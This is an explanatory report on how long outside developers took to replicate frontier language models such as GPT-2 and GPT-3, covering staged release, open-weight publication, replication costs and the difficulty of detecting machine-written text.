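# How long outsiders took to replicate frontier language models, and what staged release buys

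## What counts as a replication, and when the clock starts

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots and coding assistants run on these models. Since 2019 a few laboratories have announced the strongest ones and mostly kept them private. Customers send questions to the laboratory's servers and get answers back, but nobody outside the laboratory has a copy of the model. Other developers have then built something as good, sometimes in four months and sometimes in two years.

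The length of that interval matters to a laboratory deciding whether to hold a model back, because it limits how long holding back can work. It matters as much to people who must prepare for what the model can do. If a model can find security holes in software, the software's maintainers want to know how many months they have before criminals can run something equivalent. But two careful analysts can report lags for the same pair of models that differ by half a year, and both can be right, because they started or stopped the clock at different moments or used different tests of whether the models were equivalent.

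### How a model is made, and what its weights are

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The weights start out random. In pretraining, developers run an enormous quantity of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the network predicts the text badly. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Researchers measure its size in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses.

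Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then train it further on worked examples of the behaviour they want and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Heavy use of reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Another technique, distillation, trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A rival who can buy a model's outputs can thus copy some of its ability without obtaining its weights.

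Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished weights, which contain nearly everything gained from training, cost almost nothing to copy. The 175 billion weights of GPT-3, which the American laboratory OpenAI announced in 2020, take up about 350 gigabytes, less than many laptops can store. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, and closed if the developer keeps them and offers access only through its own service or not at all.

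With a closed model, the developer can watch for abuse, block a user or fix a fault for everybody at once. It can do none of this once strangers have the weights, because they can run the model on their own machines and retrain it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Websites that host the file can take it down, which deters casual users, but anyone determined can find another copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has already released. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself. Tse and colleagues add that weights without the training data and code do not let anyone repeat the training, and that the largest open-weight models still need a lot of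 computing power and skill to run, so the danger of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from people with resources.

### Four results that go by one name

A frontier model is one whose performance is at or near the best of any model when it is announced. People use "replicating" a frontier model to mean any of four different things.

The most demanding kind of replication is to retrain the same design. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier defines a replication as a model trained from random weights, with an architecture identical to the original's, whose scores differ from the original's by no more than 2% on the same benchmarks. By then, only one deliberate attempt to replicate GPT-3 had succeeded, Meta's OPT-175B. It barely qualified, with accuracy about 2% lower on average over 14 benchmarks. Cottier calls the threshold somewhat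 arbitrary and says he chose it partly because Meta's own paper described the two models as comparable, so the threshold was not set independently of the one model that met it.

The definition excludes most of the ways a capability spreads. It leaves out open publication by the original developer, independent discovery of the same idea by two teams, and what Cottier calls incremental research, in which a team makes a modest change to a known method and gets something comparable or better. Most of GPT-3's early rivals came from incremental research, including Gopher, a stronger model from the London laboratory DeepMind. Cottier also set aside leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have played a part so far. The definition also requires a published design to compare against. Every developer in his case studies had disclosed its architecture and training settings. When a developer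 keeps these secret, an outsider cannot know whether a copy is exact.

When a model's design is secret, the only workable standard is replication by capability, which means the new model must match the old one's scores but can have any design. This standard is better for most purposes, even though it sounds looser, because the number of layers in a model doesn't matter to someone who wants to use or misuse it. The hard part is then choosing the tests.

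Matching the scores with downloadable weights goes a step further than matching them with a closed model, because it makes the capability available to people whom no company can cut off. A closed rival only adds another company that can monitor its users and cut them off.

Finally, a model may match the leader at one narrow skill, and this can happen earlier or later than a general match. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of that research group's measurements, puts open-weight models about four months behind closed ones on a general index in early 2026 but six to seven months behind in cyber skills that autumn. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research with authors at the US standards agency NIST, found longer delays. It measured the time from the first system of any kind that could find real software vulnerabilities without human help, and be right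 most of the time, to the first open-weight system that could do the same. The gap was 9.9 months, or 13.7 for systems as precise as a human expert. These figures are rough. Leaving out the earliest source at either end changes the 9.9 to anything from 7.8 to 15.9. The clock also stops only when somebody has built the surrounding software and published a result on real code, which may be well after the model was good enough.

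### Six dates

For any frontier model there are six dates worth establishing:

1. First existence: the trained model is running inside the laboratory.
2. Announcement: the laboratory tells the world about it.
3. Limited access: selected partners or testers can use it.
4. General access: anyone can sign up.
5. First rival match: another developer has a model as good, by a stated test.
6. First open-weight match: a model as good is available for anyone to download.

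They can happen in a different order, and some never happen. DeepMind announced Gopher without giving the public access. A rival may match a model that is still available only to testers. Lbath and colleagues sort systems into four tiers that correspond closely to this list: inside the laboratory, with selected partners, open to anyone who signs up, and open-weight. They classify the whole system, so a public model inside a company's private software counts as private.

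The hardest date to pin down is when a model first existed. GPT-3 came out in May 2020. DeepMind's documentation dates Gopher, which surpassed it, to December 2020, seven months later. But the Gopher paper didn't appear until December 2021, so the rest of the world found out nineteen months after GPT-3's release. More recently, the American company Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. Anthropic's staff had a version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement on 7 April. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), still counts from April, because the February version may not have been the same model and outsiders don't know the equivalent dates for its competitors.

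Another good reason to start from the announcement is that it is itself a cause of replication. Cottier concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips for a model like GPT-3, but didn't know it would be so useful. The replication lag is therefore the time from a model's announcement to the first outside model that matches it on a stated test. The preparation window matters more for safety planning. It is the time between a capability's first appearance and its availability to people whom no developer can monitor or cut off.

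An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Company A finishes a model called Alder on 1 January. It announces Alder and gives a few partners access on 1 April, then opens it to everyone on 1 July. On 1 October, Company B announces Birch, which matches Alder on a broad set of tests. Company B puts Birch's weights online on 1 December.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag | What it measures |
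|---|---|---|---|
| Alder announced, 1 April | Birch announced, 1 October | 6 months | The replication lag |
| Alder open to all, 1 July | Birch announced, 1 October | 3 months | How long A had the open market to itself |
| Alder finished, 1 January | Birch's weights online, 1 December | 11 months | The preparation window |

A newspaper could report any of the three figures as the time it took to catch up. Even the eleven months overstates how long outsiders had to prepare, because nobody outside company A knew there was anything to prepare for until April, which left eight months. If Birch does clearly worse than Alder at advanced mathematics, then it has not yet caught up on a mathematics test, and by that measure the clock is still running.

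### Looking back and looking forward

People who ask how far behind a follower is may mean either of two gaps. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, and analysts can measure it today. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach where the leader is now, and analysts can only forecast it until the follower gets there.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, turns this into a procedure. It marks off each benchmark at intervals, usually of five percentage points, then starts a clock when a closed model first passes a mark and stops it when an open-weight model does. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several marks on its release on 12 September 2024, and R1, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, passed the same ones on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. That interval is both the forward-looking gap as of September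 2024 and the backward-looking gap as of January 2025. On any given day, the two kinds of gap differ only if the lag is growing or shrinking.

Each interval is listed under the later of its two dates. Listing intervals by the earlier date would make recent ones look too short, because only the gaps that have already closed can be counted.

Measuring the gap forward instead of backward can more than double it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Looking backward, scaling01 put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier on an index that pools many benchmarks. To look forward, the same analyst extended the trend of Chinese models until it reached Mythos Preview's estimated score, and got March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced that model. The uncertainty band ran from about nine to fourteen months, but it treated that score as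 exact. Mythos Preview did not affect the backward-looking figure because Kimi K3 scored far below it. When a laboratory pulls well ahead with a new model, the backward-looking gap doesn't show the lead until followers get close.

Forecasts also depend on what the leader does next. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research, at speed a, and partly by picking up the leader's results, which closes a fraction δ of the capability gap G each month. While the two keep pace, the follower reaches the leader's present level in G/(a + δG) months. If the leader halts, the follower slows down because there is less to pick up as the gap narrows. Catching up then takes (1 + u)·ln(1 + u)/u times the original lag, where u = δG/a is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own when the leader halts. With u at about 3.9, so that roughly 80%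 of the follower's progress is borrowed, a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch up. Gan took the six and twelve months from a published scenario and derived the 80% from them, so these numbers are an illustration of the mechanism rather than measurements. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it means that a lag observed while the leader is still advancing is a poor guide to how long a leader could stop before being caught.

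### Who the outsiders are, and how a laboratory holds a model back

Three groups have tried to match frontier models: academics and volunteer collectives, rival companies, and foreign laboratories. Academics and volunteers usually want to publish everything. EleutherAI, a decentralised collective, set out to replicate GPT-3, and BigScience, a community of more than a thousand researchers, built a model called BLOOM in the open. Their main obstacle is money for computing. Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3 no university, state laboratory, independent group or very small company had produced a comparable model on its own. Rival companies such as Google and Meta have the money, and their lag depends more on when they decide to try. Foreign laboratories, chiefly Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, are mostly rival companies too, but they belong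 in a separate group because a government that restrains its own industry can't restrain foreign companies, and because they now publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the leader's options from fully closed, through staged release, access on the developer's website and access for other people's software (an API), to downloadable weights and full openness. Staged release means making a model available in steps. The steps can be model sizes, as in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes two other kinds: a developer can offer an API first and the weights later, or can start with a few selected users and add more over time. A developer can also open a model gradually as its safeguards improve. In a withheld release,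 the laboratory announces a model but doesn't give the public access to it, as DeepMind did with Gopher.

Any of these arrangements can fail early. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before it released the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. When an arrangement holds, its value depends on whom it delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) analyses a "defender-first window", in which selected recipients get a model before everyone else so they can put protections in place. They gain an exclusive head start only if they finish before the public release and before any adversary finds a substitute. A well-funded adversary may find one long before a university department does, so a single replication lag can overstate the time defenders have.

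## GPT-2, 2019: a nine-month staged release overtaken after six

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Without further training, it beat the previous records on several tests of text prediction, and it could continue an opening line coherently for a page or more. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reports that it succeeded about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but could do badly on technical ones and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

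OpenAI published a technical paper on GPT-2 and a version of the model less than a tenth the size of the full one, but held back the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. Its researchers worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. They called the decision an experiment and said they weren't sure it was right.

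OpenAI acknowledged from the start that some researchers could reproduce its work and publish it. It believed that withholding the full model would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. A public copy six months later therefore does not by itself show that the plan failed. Whether it failed depends on how much the copy added to what anyone could already download, and on what people did with the extra time.

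### Four sizes in nine months

In its February announcement, OpenAI gave no release schedule and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted staged release to give people time to assess each version before the next came out.

| Version | Release by OpenAI | Days after the announcement | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 14 February 2019 | 0 | 8% |
| 355M | Early May 2019 | About 80 | 23% |
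| 774M | 20 August 2019 | 187 | 50% |
| 1.5B | 5 November 2019 | 264 | 100% |

These are OpenAI's later parameter counts. It first reported 117, 345 and 762 million for the three smaller versions, and many accounts still use those figures.

In May, when OpenAI released the 355M version to the public, it also began sharing the two larger versions privately with partners in AI and security. By August, four research partners were studying the full model. Cornell University tested how readily people believed its text, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists could use it. The University of Oregon examined its biases. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after someone fine-tuned the model (trained it further on specialised texts). OpenAI watched for signs of misuse and published a standard non-commercial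 agreement that other laboratories could use to share models with each other.

When OpenAI released the 355M version of GPT-2, it reasoned that many groups could already train a similar model, and it listed the likely timing of replication by others among the factors it had weighed. Under such a policy, the release date depends partly on the replication lag. If outsiders seem close to replicating a model, withholding it achieves less, so the developer releases it sooner.

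### How two students built a copy

OpenAI noted in its 20 August post that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, put one online. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained in *OpenGPT-2* how they had done it. They needed code, a large body of text and a great deal of computing, and they got most of each from other people.

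The code came from Grover, a GPT-2-style model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had revealed in May. They built Grover to study how to detect machine-written news, and initially kept its larger versions private but made the code available. Gokaslan and Cohen changed the code so that the model would learn the same task as GPT-2. They largely kept the hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step.

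OpenAI had not released its dataset, WebText, but it had explained that the data came from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. The students started from a public archive of Reddit posts and an existing open-source program for downloading the linked pages. Gokaslan and Cohen describe the process in *Open WebText*. They removed duplicate links and links to files that weren't web pages, then split the downloading among several machines. They extracted the text and kept only what was in English. They left out Wikipedia because many benchmarks draw on it. They compared documents by their overlapping five-item sequences and dropped those that were too similar. Lastly, they discarded anything shorter than 128 tokens, or units of text, because short pages tended to be incoherent.

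The resulting corpus, OpenWebText, was similar to WebText but not identical. After building it, the students could compare it with 260,000 WebText documents that OpenAI had published. Those documents were 40 to 1,024 tokens long, measured in the word fragments that GPT-2 reads. OpenWebText documents had to be at least 128 tokens long, with tokens defined differently, and had no maximum length.

Google supplied the computing power through its TensorFlow Research Cloud, which gives researchers free access to its chips. Gokaslan and colleagues estimated that the training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, and said that slower methods would be considerably cheaper.

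They then compared the two models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options for what comes next. OpenGPT-2 had similar perplexities to GPT-2 on most datasets, which is a looser standard than the 2% margin Cottier later used for copies of GPT-3. The students also could not be sure they were running the test as OpenAI had, because they tried several times to get the details of the evaluation from OpenAI's researchers and failed.

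Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to copy, and that two students with no previous experience in language modelling had just shown otherwise. They wrote that an overwhelming number of people could do the same. That was probably true of anyone with access to Google's chips, but it understates the expertise involved, much of which was available in public repositories by August 2019. Professional researchers had already written and tested the training code, and somebody else had written the downloading program.

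The students' work added to that stock. Four years later, people were still downloading their dataset, OpenWebText, nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

### What the copy added after 189 days

The copy was available on 22 August, 189 days (a little over six months) after 14 February. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, 264 days (a little under nine months) after 14 February and 75 days after the copy. The August date could be off by a few days, but the lag must be between 187 and 196 days, because Gokaslan and colleagues mention the 774M model, which OpenAI released on 20 August, and a news article of 29 August already describes Cohen's copy.

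Surveys by Cornell researchers give some idea of how much difference those 75 days made. The researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the four model sizes on a scale of ten. OpenAI reported in November that the 355M version scored 6.07, the 774M version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. If OpenGPT-2 wrote as well as the full GPT-2, its text was 0.19 of a point more credible than that of the 774M version, which OpenAI had released two days earlier. OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to publish the full model. By the same measure, most of the increase in credibility had come with the August release, so withholding the full model protected people from very little, whether or not anyone copied it. Credibility was the part of the danger for which OpenAI had numbers, but a larger model may also need less human sifting to produce usable text.

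### The copies nobody released

The 189 days are the time to the first full-size copy that anyone could download, but private copies came sooner. In August OpenAI reported that since February it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2. It named none of them and gave no dates or test scores, explaining that these conversations involved proprietary systems and that it was often unclear whom to approach. We have only OpenAI's word for the count, but it had little to gain from exaggerating how easily others had matched it.

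Several other developers also chose to hold back models. Hugging Face, a company that makes tools for language models, decided in May not to release a large GPT-2. Grover's makers adopted a staged release. When the startup AI21 Labs released its text generator HAIM in August, it offered only a 345M version, saying this matched the public sizes of Grover and GPT-2. OpenAI's decision thus seems to have slowed publication more than replication, partly because other developers also held back.

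Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who later co-founded EleutherAI, also attempted a replication that he did not release. His *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) reports about 200 hours of work, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 in cloud bills. Through a free programme, Google lent him a cluster of chips more powerful than OpenAI's, and he trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on it for about a week. In June he announced that he would release the model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

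The model turned out to be poor. Leahy had let training and test data mix, and had judged the model mainly by its hardware and its fidelity to the published design. OpenAI helped him measure it properly. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) gives the perplexities, where lower is better:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

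Leahy doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He blamed his training setup. He didn't have OpenAI's training code, so he had guessed at some settings, including how the size of the weight adjustments should change during training. He had also used a different algorithm for adjusting the weights because the usual one needed too much memory. Gokaslan and Cohen reused settings that had already worked for Grover. Both attempts had plenty of donated computing, so working code seems to be a large part of the difference between them, though two attempts are too few to be sure.

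Leahy decided against release six days after setting out his plan. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a 2019 discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes his reasons. An hour's conversation with three OpenAI researchers had not convinced him, but he changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. The argument that persuaded him had little to do with GPT-2. It was that someone will eventually build a truly dangerous model, and by then researchers need to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns, including those that prove mistaken. He also feared that releasing even a weak model could reduce the computing someone needed to build a better one. Leahy still stood by most of his case for releasing this particular model.

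Some commenters replied that withholding the model was symbolic, because it was worse than what OpenAI had already released, and Leahy agreed. His case shows that an outsider with a laptop and borrowed chips would listen to an argument about norms. But he gave up little by withholding his model, and nobody knows what he would have done with one that worked.

Meanwhile, in August the chipmaker NVIDIA trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model of the same design as GPT-2, more than five times its size, in its Megatron-LM project. This showed that a company with its own chips could train a model of GPT-2's size, though size alone doesn't determine how well a model performs. OpenAI acknowledged that by November others had also released larger language models. It finished its planned schedule anyway, more to give the field one complete example of a staged release than to keep GPT-2 from anyone.

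### Misuse and detection

The partners' studies supported some of the original worries. In one Cornell experiment, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and used it to generate propaganda for each ideology.

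In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of actual misuse, only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. It conceded that it could not know of every threat and that determined people could build their own models. The finding is weak evidence because OpenAI could not monitor the use of downloaded weights. It is equally consistent with caution having worked and with GPT-2 never having been good enough to be useful to criminals. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, later reconsidered the decision and stressed how hard it is to time a forecast even when the idea behind it is right, as the software developer Simon Willison recounts in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024).

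GPT-2's text was hard to detect reliably. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the lab had said in August that a usable system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. If machines wrote 1% of a million posts on a website, a detector that correctly classified 95% of both human and machine posts would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written ones. It would also wrongly flag 49,500 posts by people, so about five in six flagged posts would be false positives. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990.

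In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that withholding had made this problem worse. He thought it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for detecting the text they generated.

OpenAI's own actions partly answer Cohen's objection. In May it had published large collections of text from all four sizes of GPT-2, including the two it was still withholding, with about 250,000 samples for each combination of model and setting. To build its detector, OpenAI took RoBERTa, an existing language model with at most 355 million parameters, and trained it to tell GPT-2's text from web pages. Outsiders could have done much the same with the published samples, without the full weights. But samples from the original model can't show what its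 text looks like after an adversary has fine-tuned it, and OpenAI had found that fine-tuning made detection less accurate. To study that at full size, a researcher needed the weights, which before August meant being one of OpenAI's partners or training a copy. Cohen's objection therefore holds for research on fine-tuned text but is too broad as a claim about detection in general. OpenAI also noted that publishing the detector would help adversaries evade detection.

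Clark defended the policy as a precedent, an argument that did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. He told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create one because none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, saw little use in staging the release of something so easy to replicate, but she also thought the precedent might help later projects. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but questioned the fanfare.

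### From $43,000 to $73

Repeating GPT-2 now costs far less than it did in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has spent years rewriting GPT-2's training as short, public programs. He estimates that the original run used 32 of Google's chips for a week and cost about $43,000. In January 2026 he beat the full model's score in 3.04 hours on one server with eight NVIDIA chips, for about $73, according to figures that Willison (2026) reproduces. The score is from CORE, which combines 22 evaluations of language ability, so this is replication by capability. Karpathy's model had a different design and was trained on different data.

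Another figure in circulation, $20, comes from a May 2024 run described in Willison (2024), *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*. That run reproduced only the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released on the first day.

Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026) attributes the 600-fold saving to faster chips, software that uses them more efficiently, a better algorithm for adjusting the weights, changes to the model's design and cleaner training text. Other people had already published many of these improvements in a related contest to train small GPT-2 models as quickly as possible. In March 2026 a change of dataset cut the training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Apidog, a software vendor, lists a later record of 1.65 hours, set with the help of an AI agent. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, now treats such contests as one way to measure how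 much agents speed up AI research.

None of these prices includes failed runs or the work of finding the right settings, which is where Leahy went wrong. Karpathy's two endpoints imply that the cost fell about 2.5-fold a year on average, halving roughly every nine months, which is about as long as OpenAI's staged release lasted. That average covers seven years, so the cost may have been falling faster or slower in 2019.

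## GPT-3, 2020 to 2022: seven months for a rival, two years for public weights

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. The model largely kept GPT-2's design but had 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, and it could often do a new task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no further training. Unlike with GPT-2, OpenAI released no weights, not even those of a smaller version. It offered GPT-3 only through an API, which let it monitor how people used the model.

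Training GPT-3 took about a hundred times as much compute as GPT-2, more than two students with donated chips could manage. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but kept it private. Outsiders couldn't get the weights of a model that seemed to match GPT-3 until May 2022, 23 months after the paper, and they had to apply to Meta for them. Both figures come from Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, but Cottier later came to doubt that the model Meta released matched GPT-3, as the 23-month figure assumes.

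### Nine case studies

Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly between April and August 2022, and wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. He used public sources and questioned roughly 30 experts, about 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. He also did a quicker survey of every similar model he could find up to 1 September 2022.

He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it met two main conditions. It had to be a dense network, which uses all its weights for every prediction, and its developer had to have used at least 10²³ FLOP to train it to predict text. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Compute is an imperfect measure of ability, because a developer can waste it, so he also compared scores wherever two papers reported results on the same benchmarks.

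Cottier acknowledges that many of his estimates span a factor of ten, that he generalises from a few cases in one field, and that he bases many of his conclusions more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. He also notes that his manager reviewed the whole study but was not an expert in the subject and did not vet the reasoning thoroughly. The release dates and model sizes are reliable because developers published them. The costs and the estimates of what would have happened in other circumstances are his own careful guesses, so the ranges below, which he thought 90% likely to contain the true value, matter as much as the central figures.

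### Who matched GPT-3, and in which language

The completion dates in this table are mostly Cottier's estimates, and some could be off by several months. The verdicts in the last column are also his.

| Model and developer | Parameters | Finished | Announced | Weights in 2022 | Against GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α, Huawei and partners | 200B | About Oct 2020 | Apr 2021 | Private | Worse |
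| Gopher, DeepMind | 280B | Dec 2020 | Dec 2021 | Private | Better |
| HyperCLOVA, Naver | 204B | By May 2021 | May 2021 | Private | Even odds that it was as good |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo, AI21 Labs | 178B | About June 2021 | Aug 2021 | Private, with an API | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530B | About July 2021 | Oct 2021 | Private | Better |
| Yuan 1.0, Inspur | 245B | About July 2021 | Oct 2021 | Private, with an API | Probably as good, in Chinese |
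| ERNIE 3.0 Titan, Baidu | 260B | About Sept 2021 | Dec 2021 | Private | Probably as good, in Chinese |
| PaLM, Google | 540B | About Nov 2021 | Apr 2022 | Private | Better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI | 20B | Jan 2022 | Feb 2022 | Open to all | Worse |
| OPT-175B, Meta | 175B | Jan 2022 | May 2022 | On request | Similar, later revised to worse |
| BLOOM, BigScience | 176B | July 2022 | July 2022 | Open to all | Similar, later revised to worse |
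| GLM-130B, Tsinghua University | 130B | By Aug 2022 | Aug 2022 | On request | Probably better |

DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020. DeepMind (2021) announced it a year later, on 8 December 2021, alongside a study of the risks of language models and a paper on a more efficient design. InfoQ (2022) reported that Gopher beat the best earlier results on 100 of 124 tasks. This is harder than beating GPT-3, because the best earlier result on each task could have come from any model.

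DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) found that greater size helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language, and less with logic and mathematics. Fortune (2021) described Gopher as equal or nearly equal to the existing very large models in those two subjects. The seven-month lag therefore applies to a broad set of tasks, and the evidence that DeepMind had moved ahead is weaker for mathematical reasoning alone.

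The Asian models are harder to compare with GPT-3 because several worked mainly in Korean or Chinese, while GPT-3 had learned mostly from English. Cottier had to rely largely on size, data and compute. Size alone misleads, since PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, but Huawei and its partners trained it on about 40 billion tokens, against GPT-3's 300 billion, and used about a sixth of the compute. Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* also warned against judging the succession of ever-larger models by size alone. For HyperCLOVA, one public database gave a compute figure that was a tenth of Cottier's estimate, so he put the odds that the model equalled GPT-3 at no better than even.

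AI21 Labs, which had limited its text generator to GPT-2's public sizes in 2019, had raised a reported $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo. A company far smaller than Google could therefore match GPT-3 in roughly a year if it was willing to spend much of its money on one model. By the end of 2021, companies in Europe, Asia and North America had models at least as good as GPT-3, but none had let outsiders download one.

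### OPT-175B, and whether it was good enough

Most of these developers set out to build something larger or different, but Meta wanted to copy GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) wrote in *OPT* that restricted access to large models had kept researchers from studying the models' biases and failures. Meta let anyone download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, along with its training code and a logbook of the problems it had run into. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply for the full model. Cottier guessed that about 1,000 people (200 to 3,000) would qualify.

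Meta's team largely copied GPT-3's published settings, partly to reduce the risk of unstable training. It also used GPT-2's public tokenizer and took some of its training text from a subset of the Pile, a large public collection that EleutherAI volunteers had assembled. That subset included OpenWebText2, a successor to the dataset that the Brown students had built to copy GPT-2.

Training was difficult even with the recipe. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on 992 NVIDIA A100 chips, and over two months hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. Sometimes the model's error suddenly jumped, and the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy, lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and tried again.

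Meta tested OPT-175B on 16 standard tasks. With no worked examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three, and results on the other three were erratic. With one or more examples, it did worse than GPT-3 on average. This shortfall mattered because GPT-3 had been remarkable for learning from examples. The comparison was also uncertain, because Meta could not reproduce OpenAI's published score on one reading test, even by running GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. The two laboratories had probably run the test differently.

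Cottier had counted OPT-175B as a replication, but only barely. After he published, other researchers told him that people who had used both OPT and GPT-3 found OPT much worse in practice. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. He said that if he were starting again, he probably would not count OPT as a successful replication.

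The end date of the lag is unsettled. BLOOM, released in July 2022, between 25 and 26 months after the GPT-3 paper, was the first model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download without applying for access. BigScience trained it on a French public supercomputer with a grant of computing time worth about $3.4 million. GLM-130B followed in August and beat GPT-3 by about one percentage point on MMLU (a broad knowledge exam), four on LAMBADA and nine on a set of varied reasoning tasks. Its developers had chosen which results to highlight, but Cottier still thought it was better than GPT-3 overall. In October 2022, researchers still had to apply for GLM-130B's weights.

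Cottier was 90% confident that, as of 15 November 2022, no model that anyone could freely download was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. By that test, the lag had already passed 29 months. Meta's Llama, the next strong candidate, came in early 2023. Two years is therefore a fair estimate of how long researchers waited for a model of GPT-3's size and roughly its ability, but it understates how long everyone else waited for a model as good as GPT-3.

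### Why the copy cost a seventh as much

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12M ($5M to $33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M to $2.3M) |
| All compute, including trials and failures | $49M ($15M to $130M) | $6M ($4M to $10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time to build | 92 days | 78 days |

The final run cost about seven times less the second time. Cottier derived the project totals by assuming that each project spent about three times (two to five times) the cost of its final run, so the totals don't separately confirm that difference. He based the multiplier on intuition and one expert's opinion.

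Better chips explain much of the saving. OpenAI used NVIDIA's V100, which can do at most 125 trillion operations a second. Meta used the A100, which can do 312 trillion, and by 2022 the two cost about the same to rent from Google. Meta also kept its chips busier. By the developers' own figures, GPT-3's training achieved 21% of the chips' top speed and OPT's 47%. Each A100 therefore did about 147 trillion useful operations a second, 5.6 times the V100's 26 trillion. That accounts for most of the sevenfold saving, although developers may measure utilisation differently.

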